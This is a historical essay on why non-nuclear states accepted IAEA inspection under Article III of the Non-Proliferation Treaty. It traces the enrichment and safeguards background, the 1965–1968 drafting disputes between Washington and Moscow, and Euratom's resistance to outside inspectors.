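# Why non-nuclear states accepted inspection under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

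## What was inspected before the treaty, and what did the treaty add?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear state and promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III also requires non-nuclear states to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, check the nuclear material in their civil industry. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. West Germany and Japan had substantial nuclear industries that competed with firms in the exempt countries, so their acceptance of inspection needs some explaining.

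By 1968, most countries with a reactor had already admitted inspectors of some kind, on narrower terms than the treaty would require.

### Why civil plants need watching

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the lighter isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors today run on uranium enriched to about 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 93%. The same kind of enrichment plant can produce both, and going from 5% to 93% takes less work than the percentages suggest.

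In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculates enrichment effort in separative work units, the standard measure. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% uranium-235 takes about 202 units from natural uranium. Producing it from 5% reactor fuel takes 19.7 kilograms of the fuel and only 58 more units, because the fuel maker has already done about 144 units of the work. A would-be bomb maker who starts with reactor fuel therefore has 71% of the work done before anyone breaks any commitment. Most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238 while it is still abundant. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, and reactor fuel has 19.

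A large power reactor needs about 146,000 separative work units of enrichment a year. By Holdren's figures, the same capacity could produce enough highly enriched uranium each year for about 15 crude bombs using 50 kilograms each, or roughly twice as many bombs of a more efficient design. His example assumes modern centrifuges, but the proportions also held for the plants of the 1960s, because the separative work needed per kilogram depends only on the uranium-235 concentrations.

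A bomb can also be made with plutonium-239, which forms over hours and days after some of the uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons. By the time ordinary reactor fuel is spent, it contains more plutonium than uranium-235, according to the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium from the rest of the spent fuel, and the plutonium's owner can then use it in new fuel or in a weapon.

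### What an inspector checks

Safeguards are the accounting, measurement and inspection meant to show that nobody has moved civil nuclear material into weapons, which is called diversion. The method is close to a financial audit. A plant operator records what comes in, what goes out and what is on hand, and inspectors compare the records with the material. They count items, measure, take samples for a laboratory and put metal seals on containers so they can tell if someone has tried to open one. Cameras can record a storage area between visits.

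Fuel rods are easy to count, but the accounts of a reprocessing plant never balance exactly, because the material is in solution or powder and every measurement of it has an error. David Fischer's *History of the IAEA* describes the agency's first inspection of such a plant, at West Valley in New York State in 1967. (Fischer helped to draft the agency's statute as a South African diplomat and then worked there for some 25 years, so he is well informed but not detached.) Ten inspectors followed ten tons of spent fuel through the plant, and less than 0.3% of the material remained unaccounted for, which could still be nearly 30 kilograms. Almost all of that would have been uranium of no direct use in a bomb, but separated plutonium is harder to measure accurately, and a few kilograms of it matter much more. Inspectors can report that any shortfall is within the expected error, but they can't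 guarantee that nothing has gone missing.

### Checks on what a buyer had bought

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers share the peaceful uses of the atom through an international agency. Under Atoms for Peace, the policy that grew out of the speech, the United States became an exporter of reactors and fuel. By the end of 1959 it had cooperation agreements with 42 countries (Fischer, 2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*), and the agreements required safeguards.

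Deborah Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, reconstructs the terms the United States set for buyers, largely from the files of the US Atomic Energy Commission. A buyer had to keep records and admit American inspectors to any place at any time. It could send spent fuel for reprocessing only to a site the United States accepted, and it had to accept controls on transfers to third countries. If it cheated, the only penalty was that the agreement ended and it had to return the material, because the buyers were considered friends.

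Competition for sales weakened these terms. Britain sold power reactors to Italy and Japan without requiring safeguards on the natural uranium that fuelled them. The Soviet Union required no formal safeguards, although it took back its customers' spent fuel and sent technicians, some of them trained to spot diversion. In 1958 the United States dropped its own rule against exporting fuel enriched above 20%, partly because the British had no such rule and were winning customers. The sources differ somewhat on when exports above that limit began. *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006), by George Bunn, who helped negotiate Article III for the United States, describes highly enriched uranium as part of the programme from its beginning, whereas in Ozga's documents the early research agreements of 1955 stay below the limit. Either way, research reactors around the world ended up with uranium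 that could possibly be used in weapons, under whatever checks the seller required. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq tried to make a bomb from fuel of this kind.

The IAEA was supposed to take over inspections, but for some years it could not. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, it had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard in 1957 and for a while afterwards. Its statute gave inspectors wide access on paper, but India had won a clause limiting safeguards to what was relevant to a particular project or arrangement, so the agency had no right to inspect the rest of a country's programme. The Soviet Union called the system a "spider's web" for catching developing countries. The agency's board approved its first safeguards in January 1959, for a small Japanese research reactor called JRR-3 and the uranium that Canada had in effect donated to it. Canada and Japan had brought the case to get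 the system started. The first inspection took place in Norway in 1962.

By then the board had set rules for inspectors' conduct, and these 1961 rules show how little governments liked inspection. A state could refuse any individual inspector. It got a week's notice of a normal visit, including the inspectors' names, when and where they would arrive, and a list of what they would inspect. It chose where they crossed the border and which routes they took, and it could send its own officials with them. Fischer remembers governments as "taken aback, even shocked" that foreigners would inspect their most advanced industry.

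In June 1963 the Soviet Union abruptly came out in favour of IAEA safeguards. Fischer gives some weight to the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and to Soviet regret at having helped China towards a bomb, but has no doubt that the underlying cause was worry about West Germany's nuclear programme. With both superpowers in support, the IAEA's board extended the safeguards rules to reactors of every size, then to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968. The United States decided that IAEA inspectors should replace American ones under its new and amended agreements everywhere outside Euratom. Every partner except Japan objected, because they were on good terms with the American inspectors and feared that the IAEA might send a national of a hostile state. They gave way because they depended on the United States for nuclear supplies and many of their agreements were coming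 up for amendment. These governments had therefore accepted inspectors they did not want before the treaty existed.

But the system remained small. In June 1964 the IAEA's agreements covered 36 reactors in 11 states. Six years later the agency had agreements with 32 states, but they covered only ten power reactors.

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany had their own inspectors under the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which they had formed in 1957. Under a 1958 agreement, the United States supplied Euratom with reactors and fuel and let it carry out its own inspections. The IAEA's director general, the American Sterling Cole, fought hard against this decision, and the American governor on the agency's board warned that without a compromise they might as well consider the IAEA finished. But Eisenhower and the State Department thought it more important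 to tie West Germany into a united Western Europe. Euratom's members would defend this privilege throughout the NPT negotiation.

### What the treaty added

Six of the treaty's eleven articles matter for the argument over inspection. In the text published by the IAEA they come to this:

- Article I: the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear state get them.
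- Article II: the non-nuclear states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them.
- Article III: the non-nuclear states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and every party agrees to export such material, and the equipment specially made for it, to non-nuclear states only under those safeguards.
- Article IV: all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to share the technology.
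- Article VI: all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament.
- Article X: any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a step that Iranian members of parliament debated in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

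Under the older agreements, inspection applied to what a supplier had delivered. A country that bought one reactor from the United States and built another from its own designs, with its own uranium, had to open the American one to inspectors but could keep them out of the other. Article III extended inspection to all "source" material (natural uranium and thorium) and all "special fissionable" material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in peaceful use on a non-nuclear state's territory or under its control anywhere, whoever made it. Inspectors went from watching single plants and shipments to following material through a country's entire fuel cycle. The requirement leaves a gap because it covers only peaceful use, while the treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use. A non-nuclear state may therefore fuel a submarine with enriched uranium and remove that uranium from inspection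 under an agreed procedure.

The size of this change depended on the country. By Fischer's account, Euratom was already running a comprehensive safeguards system in 1958, so for West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries the treaty changed who did the inspecting more than what was inspected. Inspectors would now come from outside Euratom. Article III also had precedents. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America required safeguards on entire nuclear programmes. At the IAEA's 1966 conference, Norway proposed the same for every state without nuclear weapons, and Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept it if West Germany did.

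In *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, published in 1980, Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official then chairing the IAEA's board, saw a deeper change in what states received for accepting limits. Under Atoms for Peace, they had been used to accepting limits only in return for assistance. Under the treaty, they accepted total and permanent limits in return for a concession they had made themselves, giving up the bomb. This contrast may be a little too neat, since Article IV promises help with peaceful technology and many of these states went on buying their fuel abroad. But the treaty does not promise a state any particular delivery in return for allowing inspection of a plant it had built itself. Goldschmidt thought that this imbalance made the non-nuclear states all the more insistent on compensation for their civil industries.

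### Who was at the table

The negotiation took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. The two had agreed on its membership in December 1961, adding eight countries to an earlier committee of ten. The eight were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). None belonged to NATO or the Warsaw Treaty, as Canada's delegate noted in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1218th Meeting* (1961). The Western members were the United States, Britain, Canada, Italy and France, and the Eastern members were the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

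France never took its seat on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which negotiated the treaty. Like the other nuclear powers, it did not want more states to acquire nuclear weapons, but it had already criticised the 1963 test ban as discriminatory, and it dismissed the new treaty as the non-armament of the unarmed. In 1968 it told the United Nations that it would not sign but would behave exactly as the signatories did.

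West Germany and Japan had no seat at the negotiations. Of the six Euratom countries, only Italy took part, and Bunn says it had not been very active in Euratom. The countries with the most to lose from inspection therefore had to work largely through Washington, where the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) led for the American side and the State Department worried about America's allies. They could also apply pressure by signing the treaty and then delaying ratification.

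In Goldschmidt's reading, Moscow mainly wanted the IAEA to verify that West Germany did not acquire nuclear weapons, and was willing to open its own allies to inspection in exchange. The Americans wanted strict rules for everyone, with the IAEA checking compliance. India and Brazil complained of discrimination and wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions. On 24 August 1967 the two chairmen submitted identical drafts of the treaty. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* records that these drafts still had no text for Article III.

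## How did the wording of Article III change between 1965 and 1968?

The first American draft, of 17 August 1965, did not require any state to accept inspection. By August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that non-nuclear states should have to accept it, but they left Article III blank because they could not agree on who would inspect Western Europe.

### The first drafts, 1965 and 1966

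In the 1965 draft, each party undertook only "to cooperate in facilitating the application of" IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards" to peaceful nuclear activities. "Equivalent" safeguards meant Euratom's. According to Bunn, the head of the American delegation told the Geneva committee that the article only indicated a line of policy and did not contain "precise or completely-formulated obligations."

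ACDA had proposed mandatory IAEA safeguards for non-nuclear states in May 1964, according to its own classified account of the negotiation, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018). Three months later, ACDA was ready to accept a treaty without safeguards if the Soviet Union refused them. Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, attributes the weak article of 1965 to pressure from Britain and Italy in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999).

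The US Atomic Energy Commission and Senator John Pastore pressed for stronger wording. Early in 1966 William Foster, the director of ACDA, showed the Italians a binding version. They objected that it discriminated against non-nuclear states, and proposed that every party either accept safeguards or "cooperate in facilitating" them, which would have let any state choose the weaker obligation. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, favoured a stronger article but was unwilling to lose an otherwise acceptable treaty over it.

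The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 had no safeguards article, although the Soviet Union by then supported the IAEA's system. In March 1966 the Soviet delegate said that Moscow would consider using IAEA safeguards, and that the other problems would be easy to solve once the two sides had settled Articles I and II. In July Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, told the committee that non-nuclear states should be obliged to accept IAEA or equivalent safeguards. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States changed its draft to reflect these statements.

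The drafts that left the inspection article blank were those of 24 August 1967, as the United Nations record shows. Bunn remembers a new American draft in 1966 that omitted the article, but he is almost certainly mistaken. The Americans submitted amendments on 21 March 1966, which ACDA had drafted as changes to Articles I, II and IV, and Timerbaev confirms that the inspection article kept its original form.

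On 17 November 1966, in private talks in New York, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged draft sentences that would make inspection compulsory. Timerbaev gives both in Russian, so the translations here convey only their sense. The Soviet draft required non-nuclear states to put all their peaceful nuclear activities under the IAEA. The American draft required them to accept international safeguards on the same activities but didn't name the IAEA. The two governments argued mainly about that omission for the next fourteen months.

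### What the Soviet Union wanted

In September 1966 I. D. Morokhov, who led the Soviet delegation to the IAEA, told Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that his government was mainly concerned about West Germany. He said that if the Americans could get West German reactors under IAEA safeguards, the Soviet Union would have to make sure Eastern Europe accepted them too. By December Seaborg had the strong impression that Moscow would accept compulsory safeguards if there were no inspections inside the Soviet Union and the treaty's wording did not make Euratom the IAEA's equal.

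In November 1967 Samuel De Palma of the American delegation told a Soviet colleague that Moscow was hardly in a position to "insist" on IAEA safeguards for others while it accepted no controls itself. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, still dismissed Euratom's inspections as verification "en famille" and accused its members of trying to evade honest checks.

The Soviet Union also worried about countries other than West Germany. A 1966 Soviet Foreign Ministry paper for the party's Central Committee named ten countries that might soon start making nuclear weapons. It described West Germany as especially dangerous, but also listed India, Japan, Sweden, Israel and Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally. American officials concluded in January 1968 that China's nuclear progress and the 1967 Middle East war had broadened Moscow's interest in the treaty beyond its original motive, which they described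 as putting "an extra layer of controls" on West Germany. This seems right, though the negotiators drafting Article III still argued mostly about West Germany.

### A draft with two authors

In March 1967 the Americans offered Moscow and the Euratom countries an article that would have given the IAEA three years to arrange checks on Euratom's safeguards. West Germany rejected it. West Germany and Italy also opposed submitting the rest of the treaty without an inspection article, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised President Johnson in May to do so. Johnson proposed the idea to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at their meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June. The drafts of 24 August contained only a heading for Article III. The Soviet side wanted two identical drafts instead of one because it was not ready to present an unfinished treaty as a joint Soviet-American document.

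The next text appeared within days, and the sources disagree about who wrote it. According to the later part of the ACDA history (U.S. Department of State, 2018), it was a Soviet compromise that Ambassador Alexei Roshchin offered Foster on 1 September. Bunn remembers writing the first version himself, drawing on the Latin American treaty, the IAEA's existing rules and earlier American drafts. He added Timerbaev's suggestion that states might accept safeguards "together with other States", which would allow for Euratom without naming it. Two Soviet delegates then made changes.

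Neither the American nor the Soviet delegation had permission to go this far, so they agreed that each would report the text to its own capital as the other's draft. Foster privately told Rusk the truth. According to Timerbaev, the arrangement nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow spoke of the "Roshchin plan" and Gromyko spoke of the "Foster plan", which caused much confusion in the State Department.

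The participants' version is more believable. Bunn and Timerbaev had both worked on the problem in Geneva, though they are not fully independent witnesses, because Timerbaev relies partly on an earlier book by Bunn. ACDA's historian worked from the cables, which by Bunn's account contained the cover story. Even so, the history records that Soviet and American delegates had exchanged language just before 1 September.

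Under this text, each non-nuclear state would accept "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards" by name. The safeguards would apply to nuclear material, and the procedures would "also extend to facilities containing or to contain such materials". States would have two years to bring their agreements with the IAEA into force. West Germany's ambassador to NATO called the text the first sign that the Soviet Union understood safeguards, but found it more objectionable than the American draft. His government soon described it as a considerable step backward. Its complaints were about substance, but the Soviet label probably also counted against the text.

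### The last disputed sentence

The Americans spent two months consulting their allies before they replied. On 2 November Fisher gave Roshchin a new version with three main changes. He had removed the sentence about facilities. He had replaced a reference to activities "carried out by it anywhere" with activities "carried out under its control anywhere". And he had rewritten the opening, which became the only point still in dispute. These were the versions on the table that autumn:

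- 1 September: each non-nuclear state "undertakes to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards".
- 2 November, from the Americans: it "undertakes to accept safeguards, as set forth in an agreement" that it will negotiate with the IAEA under the agency's statute and safeguards system.
- 9 November, from Roshchin: it accepts safeguards that are themselves "in accordance with the Statute of the IAEA and the Agency's safeguards system", and an agreement with the IAEA sets them out.

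The second and third versions use almost the same words in a different order. In the American version, the IAEA's statute and safeguards system govern the agreement, so the IAEA could agree to check Euratom's work. In Roshchin's, they govern the safeguards themselves. John Leddy, the Assistant Secretary of State for Europe, thought Roshchin's wording would force Euratom to accept the IAEA's system as it stood. The British considered the difference one of presentation and suggested that a comma might settle it.

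Foster agreed with the British. He defended the American wording in public but privately advised Rusk to accept Roshchin's, because it was better for Euratom than anything Washington had told its allies it would seek. Rusk refused and pressed Gromyko to accept the 2 November text. On 18 November the Soviet Union formally accepted all but the first sentence of that text.

Rusk then asked the allies for their views on the two versions and a British alternative. Japan and the NATO members outside Euratom could accept any of the three. At a NATO meeting on 6 December, West Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg would accept only the 2 November text, the Netherlands was willing to accept it, and Italy would support none of the three.

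### The proposal to make inspection a recommendation

At this point some senior State Department officials wanted to give up on compulsory inspection. On 5 December Philip Farley, a Deputy Assistant Secretary of State, proposed an article that would merely recognise safeguards as desirable and call on the parties to work towards them. He argued that compulsory safeguards added only "marginal additional assurance", because inspectors would see only declared plants, and a state that wanted a bomb could leave the treaty anyway. He also found it incongruous for the two superpowers to delay the treaty over a provision they did not need for their own security. In his view, if the non-nuclear states wanted safeguards, they could negotiate them at the IAEA.

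Three days later Henry Owen, who chaired the department's Policy Planning Council, proposed that the United States try once more to get the 2 November text accepted, and fall back on a recommendation if that effort had not succeeded by 15 January.

ACDA opposed both men. Its main argument was that the non-nuclear states needed safeguards to reassure them about each other. Egypt, for example, would go on suspecting Israel unless somebody inspected Israeli plants, and such suspicion was one of the main pressures to build a bomb. Compulsory inspection would also reach Eastern Europe and put pressure on the Soviet Union to accept inspection at home. ACDA doubted that dropping the article would even please the allies, whose deeper objections were to giving up nuclear weapons indefinitely under Articles I and II. Dropping it after so much effort would also look like a defeat, and if people learned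 that the two sides had been a comma apart, it would look worse.

In the U.S. Department of State's summary of its reply, ACDA did not really answer Farley's point about secret plants. It argued instead that inspecting declared plants would increase confidence between neighbours, and that giving up would be politically damaging.

The sources are less clear about who stopped the proposal than about the arguments over it. Timerbaev names ACDA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Chiefs of Staff as firm opponents. The American history documents only ACDA's objections and records no decision, although the Commission's opposition would not be surprising, since it had wanted compulsory safeguards since 1965. Quite possibly nobody had to decide, because on 15 January, the day of Owen's deadline, Roshchin told Fisher that Moscow would accept the 2 November text if the Americans gave one further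 assurance.

### Johnson's letter to Kiesinger

Timerbaev explains the end of the deadlock differently. He writes that the Americans brought in the "heavy artillery" in December, when Johnson sent the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, a confidential message pressing him to accept the inspection article.

In the American record, the exchange was much milder, and Kiesinger began it. He wrote to welcome Johnson's 2 December announcement that the United States would open its civil plants to the IAEA. He hoped that the Soviet Union would at least agree to let the IAEA verify Euratom's safeguards, and feared that European integration and the free trade in nuclear materials would otherwise suffer. Johnson sent a reassuring reply on 11 December. He shared Kiesinger's hope, agreed that European integration must keep its momentum, and wrote that the American delegation was standing by the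 2 November text. He added that the IAEA needed only to be certain that nobody was diverting material to explosives, which he understood to be consistent with the German position.

The American version is probably right, because it quotes the letter and fits the state of the negotiation. West Germany had told NATO on 6 December that the 2 November text was the only one of the three that seemed to allow an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA. West Germany still wanted assurances, but Johnson had little reason to press Kiesinger to accept a text his government already preferred. The Soviet government was the one still refusing that text in December. Timerbaev may have had another message in mind, or he may have known of the letter without seeing it.

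### Why Moscow accepted

When Fisher presented the 2 November text, he said that safeguards set up by an agreement with the IAEA could not "conceivably be anything other than IAEA safeguards". Roshchin later asked him to repeat this as a formal statement. The United States preferred a different sentence, saying that the agreements must enable the IAEA to provide "assurance that no diversion is taking place". The Soviet Union accepted this on the morning of 18 January, and the two chairmen submitted the complete draft that afternoon. The 2 November wording went unchanged into that draft and later into the treaty.

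The Soviet Union gave up its own wording in return for a sentence in a speech. Timerbaev explains that Moscow expected the weaker formula to produce much the same inspection. It also believed that France, Belgium and the Netherlands did not want a West German bomb either, and so had reason to keep Euratom's inspectors honest. American officials thought delay would hurt the treaty, because the non-nuclear states were to hold their own conference in August 1968 and a complete text would be easier to defend against demands for changes.

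### Paragraph 1: material, not plants

The first paragraph of Article III applies safeguards to all nuclear material in a non-nuclear state's peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that the state is keeping its obligations under the treaty.

The Soviets had wanted the article to cover "activities" or "principal nuclear facilities", arguing that the IAEA's existing safeguards covered plants as well as material. Foster replied in August 1967 that bombs are made of material. Under a rule about material, inspectors must still enter any plant that stores or uses plutonium to account for it, but the plants themselves are not the object of inspection. Fisher thought that a separate sentence on facilities would make inspecting them look like "an end in itself". The allies also feared that such a sentence would fix the IAEA's current rules in the treaty and make them harder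 to relax.

Roshchin saw a weakness in this. A country might build a plant and declare no material in it, on the pretext that the plant was for export. Fisher found it incredible that a state would make such a claim about a major industrial installation. But Roshchin's objection resembles Farley's point about secret plants, that accounting for declared material can't reveal much about undeclared material. The Soviets gave way because they thought that controlling material, including what was inside reactors, would be enough to verify the treaty.

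The words "under its control anywhere" deal with plants abroad. Several Euratom countries shared facilities, and some of these were in France, which was exempt. Roshchin suggested an understanding that "anywhere" excluded the nuclear-weapon states. Fisher preferred to make the requirement depend on whether a state controlled the plant. A state that controls a plant abroad can ensure that safeguards are applied there, but no treaty wording could ensure this at a plant the state does not control.

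This paragraph also creates the gap for submarine fuel, because it covers only peaceful activities and aims only to prevent diversion to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The gap matters because some navies use uranium enriched enough for a bomb. The negotiators knew about such military uses. In September 1967 American officials told an Italian diplomat that the American and Soviet drafts treated "non-weapons military use" in the same way. The American history mentions the subject only in passing and does not explain the exclusion.

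### Paragraph 2: exports

The condition on exports in the second paragraph binds every party, including the nuclear-weapon states. It applies to sales to "any non-nuclear-weapon State", so it covers buyers that have not joined the treaty.

The drafting record gives no explicit reason for covering buyers outside the treaty, but without that coverage a country could have refused to sign, bought the same reactors and fuel as its neighbours and avoided inspection. Suppliers had already undercut one another on safeguards in the 1950s, and ACDA had recommended in August 1964 that they agree to export only to countries with adequate safeguards. Italy worried in 1967 that nuclear business would move to countries that stayed out of the treaty. Paragraph 2 reduced the incentive to stay out but did not remove it. It requires safeguards only on the material supplied, or the material that passes through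 supplied equipment, and not on everything the buyer owns, so countries outside the treaty faced only the narrower kind of inspection that the older agreements had required.

Exports to the nuclear-weapon states are exempt from safeguards. In October 1967, West Germany tried to remove the words "non-nuclear-weapon" from the paragraph so that trade among the nuclear powers would need safeguards too. In November it endorsed a Swedish proposal to cover all exports, but the Americans kept the exemption.

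### Paragraph 4: the timetable

The fourth paragraph obliges non-nuclear states to conclude agreements with the IAEA, "either individually or together with other States". The September text only permitted this, using the word "may", which Gromyko changed to "shall" later that month. Negotiations must begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the date of ratification for states that ratify after that period. The agreements must enter into force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations, which gave the original parties until 1 March 1972 at the latest.

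Roshchin defended the two-year total by pointing to the same period in the Latin American treaty. It was harder to settle what would happen if the time ran out. Italy feared a "guillotine", meaning that IAEA safeguards would apply automatically to any state that had not reached an agreement. In January 1968 Roshchin proposed a statement saying roughly this about the Euratom countries. Fisher objected that Euratom's own system would continue, and Roshchin replied that the Soviet Union would not object to independent systems continuing. The treaty sets a deadline but no consequence for missing it.

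## Why did Euratom resist outside inspectors, and what settled it?

Euratom's five non-nuclear members had no agreement with the IAEA in force until February 1977, almost five years after the deadline for the treaty's original parties. They already had their own inspectors, and they feared that admitting the IAEA to five member states but not to France would break up their common market in nuclear material. Under the settlement, Euratom's inspectors stayed in place and the IAEA would verify their findings.

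### What Euratom had to lose

The 1957 Rome Treaty gave Euratom more power over its members than the IAEA had over any state. Euratom legally owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in civil use. According to Ozga, its officials dealt directly with plant operators instead of going through governments, and its inspectors had a right of access to all places, data and people. If an operator broke the rules, Euratom could withdraw assistance, take over the plant or remove the material, and it could enforce an inspection through the European Court of Justice. Unlike the IAEA, it needed no agreement with a state before it could inspect, as Mohamed Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, points out. (Shaker served in Egypt's delegation at Geneva.)

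The system was weaker in practice. In the early years some firms filed reports late, filed incomplete ones or filed none at all. Shaker puts the inspectorate at 32 inspectors and assistants, and about 250 installations had registered with it by the end of 1970.

Euratom also had a different purpose from the IAEA's. It checked that owners used material as they had declared, even if that use was military. This suited France, which was making bombs. In 1961 France went further and refused inspection of its plutonium plant at Marcoule and its enrichment plant at Pierrelatte. It argued that the Rome Treaty's exemption for defence covered every step towards a weapon, whereas Euratom thought the exemption applied only once somebody started preparing the material for military use.

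The United States accepted Euratom's system in 1958, when it agreed to supply the Community without sending in American or IAEA inspectors. Ozga's documents show that the American negotiators were convinced Euratom would end the talks rather than admit either, although they foresaw that Japan and others would ask for the same treatment. Jean Monnet, the French architect of European integration, thought it "intolerable" that Europe should be under control when the United States, Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union were not. Max Kohnstamm, a Euratom official, told the Americans that the IAEA would bring neighbours whom neither side trusted into "the heart of Europe", by which he meant the Soviet bloc.

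In return, Euratom promised to consult the IAEA about making their two systems reasonably compatible, and the United States was entitled to verify Euratom's safeguards by "mutually approved scientific methods". But Euratom never began the consultations that would have let the IAEA take over. It tried to confine American checks to its headquarters because it considered visits to plants an infringement of its sovereignty. It did not let the Americans read its inspection reports or compare its records with the material in a plant. By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not judge how effective Euratom's safeguards were.

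Article III threatened to separate France from its partners. Euratom inspected French civil plants as it did German ones, and if the IAEA replaced Euratom in the other five countries, France might end up with no inspection. West Germany made this argument to the Americans in September 1967, according to the history released by the U.S. Department of State, and added that the plants the members owned jointly would be at risk. Roberto Gaja, a senior official in the Italian foreign ministry, expected France to attract nuclear investment as a result, though John Leddy of the State Department doubted it. Nuclear material also moved freely within the Community, so an agency that had to account for all of it in five countries would presumably have needed some sort of border around the sixth.

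This was a reasonable fear, though France had already removed its military plants from Euratom's control. The United States also had some means of keeping France's other plants under that control, because France depended on it for nuclear supplies. In October 1967 the United States told West Germany that it had no intention of going back to separate safeguards arrangements with France.

Shaker also gives a political reason. Euratom had serious problems in other areas, and its inspectorate was one of its successes, so defending the inspectors also meant defending Euratom's existence. West Germany valued Euratom as a symbol of its place in Western Europe. These political concerns probably explain why the members fought so hard over who would check their accounts, when most of them had accepted checks of some kind since 1958.

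### The charge of self-inspection

To outsiders, Euratom's inspections looked like friends checking each other, and the Soviet delegation called them self-inspection. At the United Nations, a Soviet delegate described Euratom as a closed group of states from a single military alliance, whose statute did not specifically forbid the military use of nuclear energy. He was right about the statute, as France showed by building nuclear weapons while a member. France distrusted outside inspectors in turn, and in 1964 Francis Perrin, the head of its atomic energy commission, told Glenn Seaborg that it opposed IAEA inspection because the inspectors could come from any country, even Russia.

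Dean Rusk was more worried that other regions would copy Euratom. In a television interview in early 1967, quoted by Timerbaev, Rusk said he had no doubt that Euratom's safeguards would prevent abuse in Western Europe. But he thought other groups of states might form small "families", inspect themselves and keep everyone else out, and he admitted that he did not yet know how to persuade some 120 other countries to accept an exception for Euratom. In a memorandum to the president's national security adviser, Spurgeon Keeny called the possible imitations "Arabatom" and "Sovatom", the latter a group in which the Soviet Union's allies would have inspected one another.

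Japan objected too, even though it was an American ally and itself disliked the IAEA's existing rules. It had no regional group to join, so the IAEA would inspect its plants while Euratom inspected those of its West German competitors. In 1968 its delegate told the United Nations that Japan expected "identical standards" for all non-nuclear states, including those with a regional system.

The charge was only partly fair. Euratom's inspectors did not all come from the country they were inspecting, and West Germany's neighbours had their own reasons to watch it closely. But nobody outside the Community could confirm that the inspectors were doing their job. Even the Atomic Energy Commission had not been able to establish enough to justify Rusk's confidence.

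### Equivalent safeguards, then a three-year limit

The American draft of 1965 avoided the problem by accepting "equivalent" safeguards alongside the IAEA's, which would have let Euratom continue as before. The Soviet Union rejected this, and in December 1966 Foster advised President Johnson that Moscow could never accept a system in which America's allies inspected one another. He recommended a determined effort to persuade the allies to accept IAEA safeguards.

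At a meeting on 4 March 1967, Rusk chose a compromise in which Euratom would keep inspecting and the IAEA would verify its safeguards. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, thought this was a mistake. In a *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, he urged Rusk to require plain IAEA safeguards, with up to three years to introduce them. Myron Kratzer of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had just returned from talks in West Germany, believed Bonn could be persuaded. He thought the Germans mainly needed a written assurance that they could refuse Soviet inspectors, and a promise of American support if anyone at the IAEA challenged the refusal. In his covering draft for the president, Fisher also warned that Moscow might reject Rusk's version because of the "implied blessing" it gave Euratom.

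Under the text that Foster gave the Soviet delegation on 24 March, states covered by another international safeguards system would help the IAEA verify that system. Euratom and the IAEA would have three years from the treaty's entry into force to agree on how to do this. If they failed, Euratom's members would have to accept the IAEA's own safeguards.

This was the "guillotine" that Italy feared. It put Euratom in a weak position, since the IAEA could refuse every proposal and wait for the three years to run out. West Germany's coalition government rejected the draft, although its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, thought it acceptable. The Soviet Union also disliked the draft and was insisting that the article mention only the IAEA, according to Thomas Hughes's *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty*, a State Department intelligence note of 12 April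 1967.

West Germany later changed its mind about the principle. In October Brandt defended the "verification solution" in the American draft as the furthest his government could go. By then the alternative was a text that named IAEA safeguards and did not mention verifying Euratom's.

### Bookkeepers and auditors

ACDA explained verification by comparing it to company accounting. In Bunn's version, Euratom's inspectors were the bookkeepers, who kept the books every day, and the IAEA's inspectors were the outside accountants, who periodically checked that the books were sound. Some Euratom experts who heard the idea were interested, and others opposed it.

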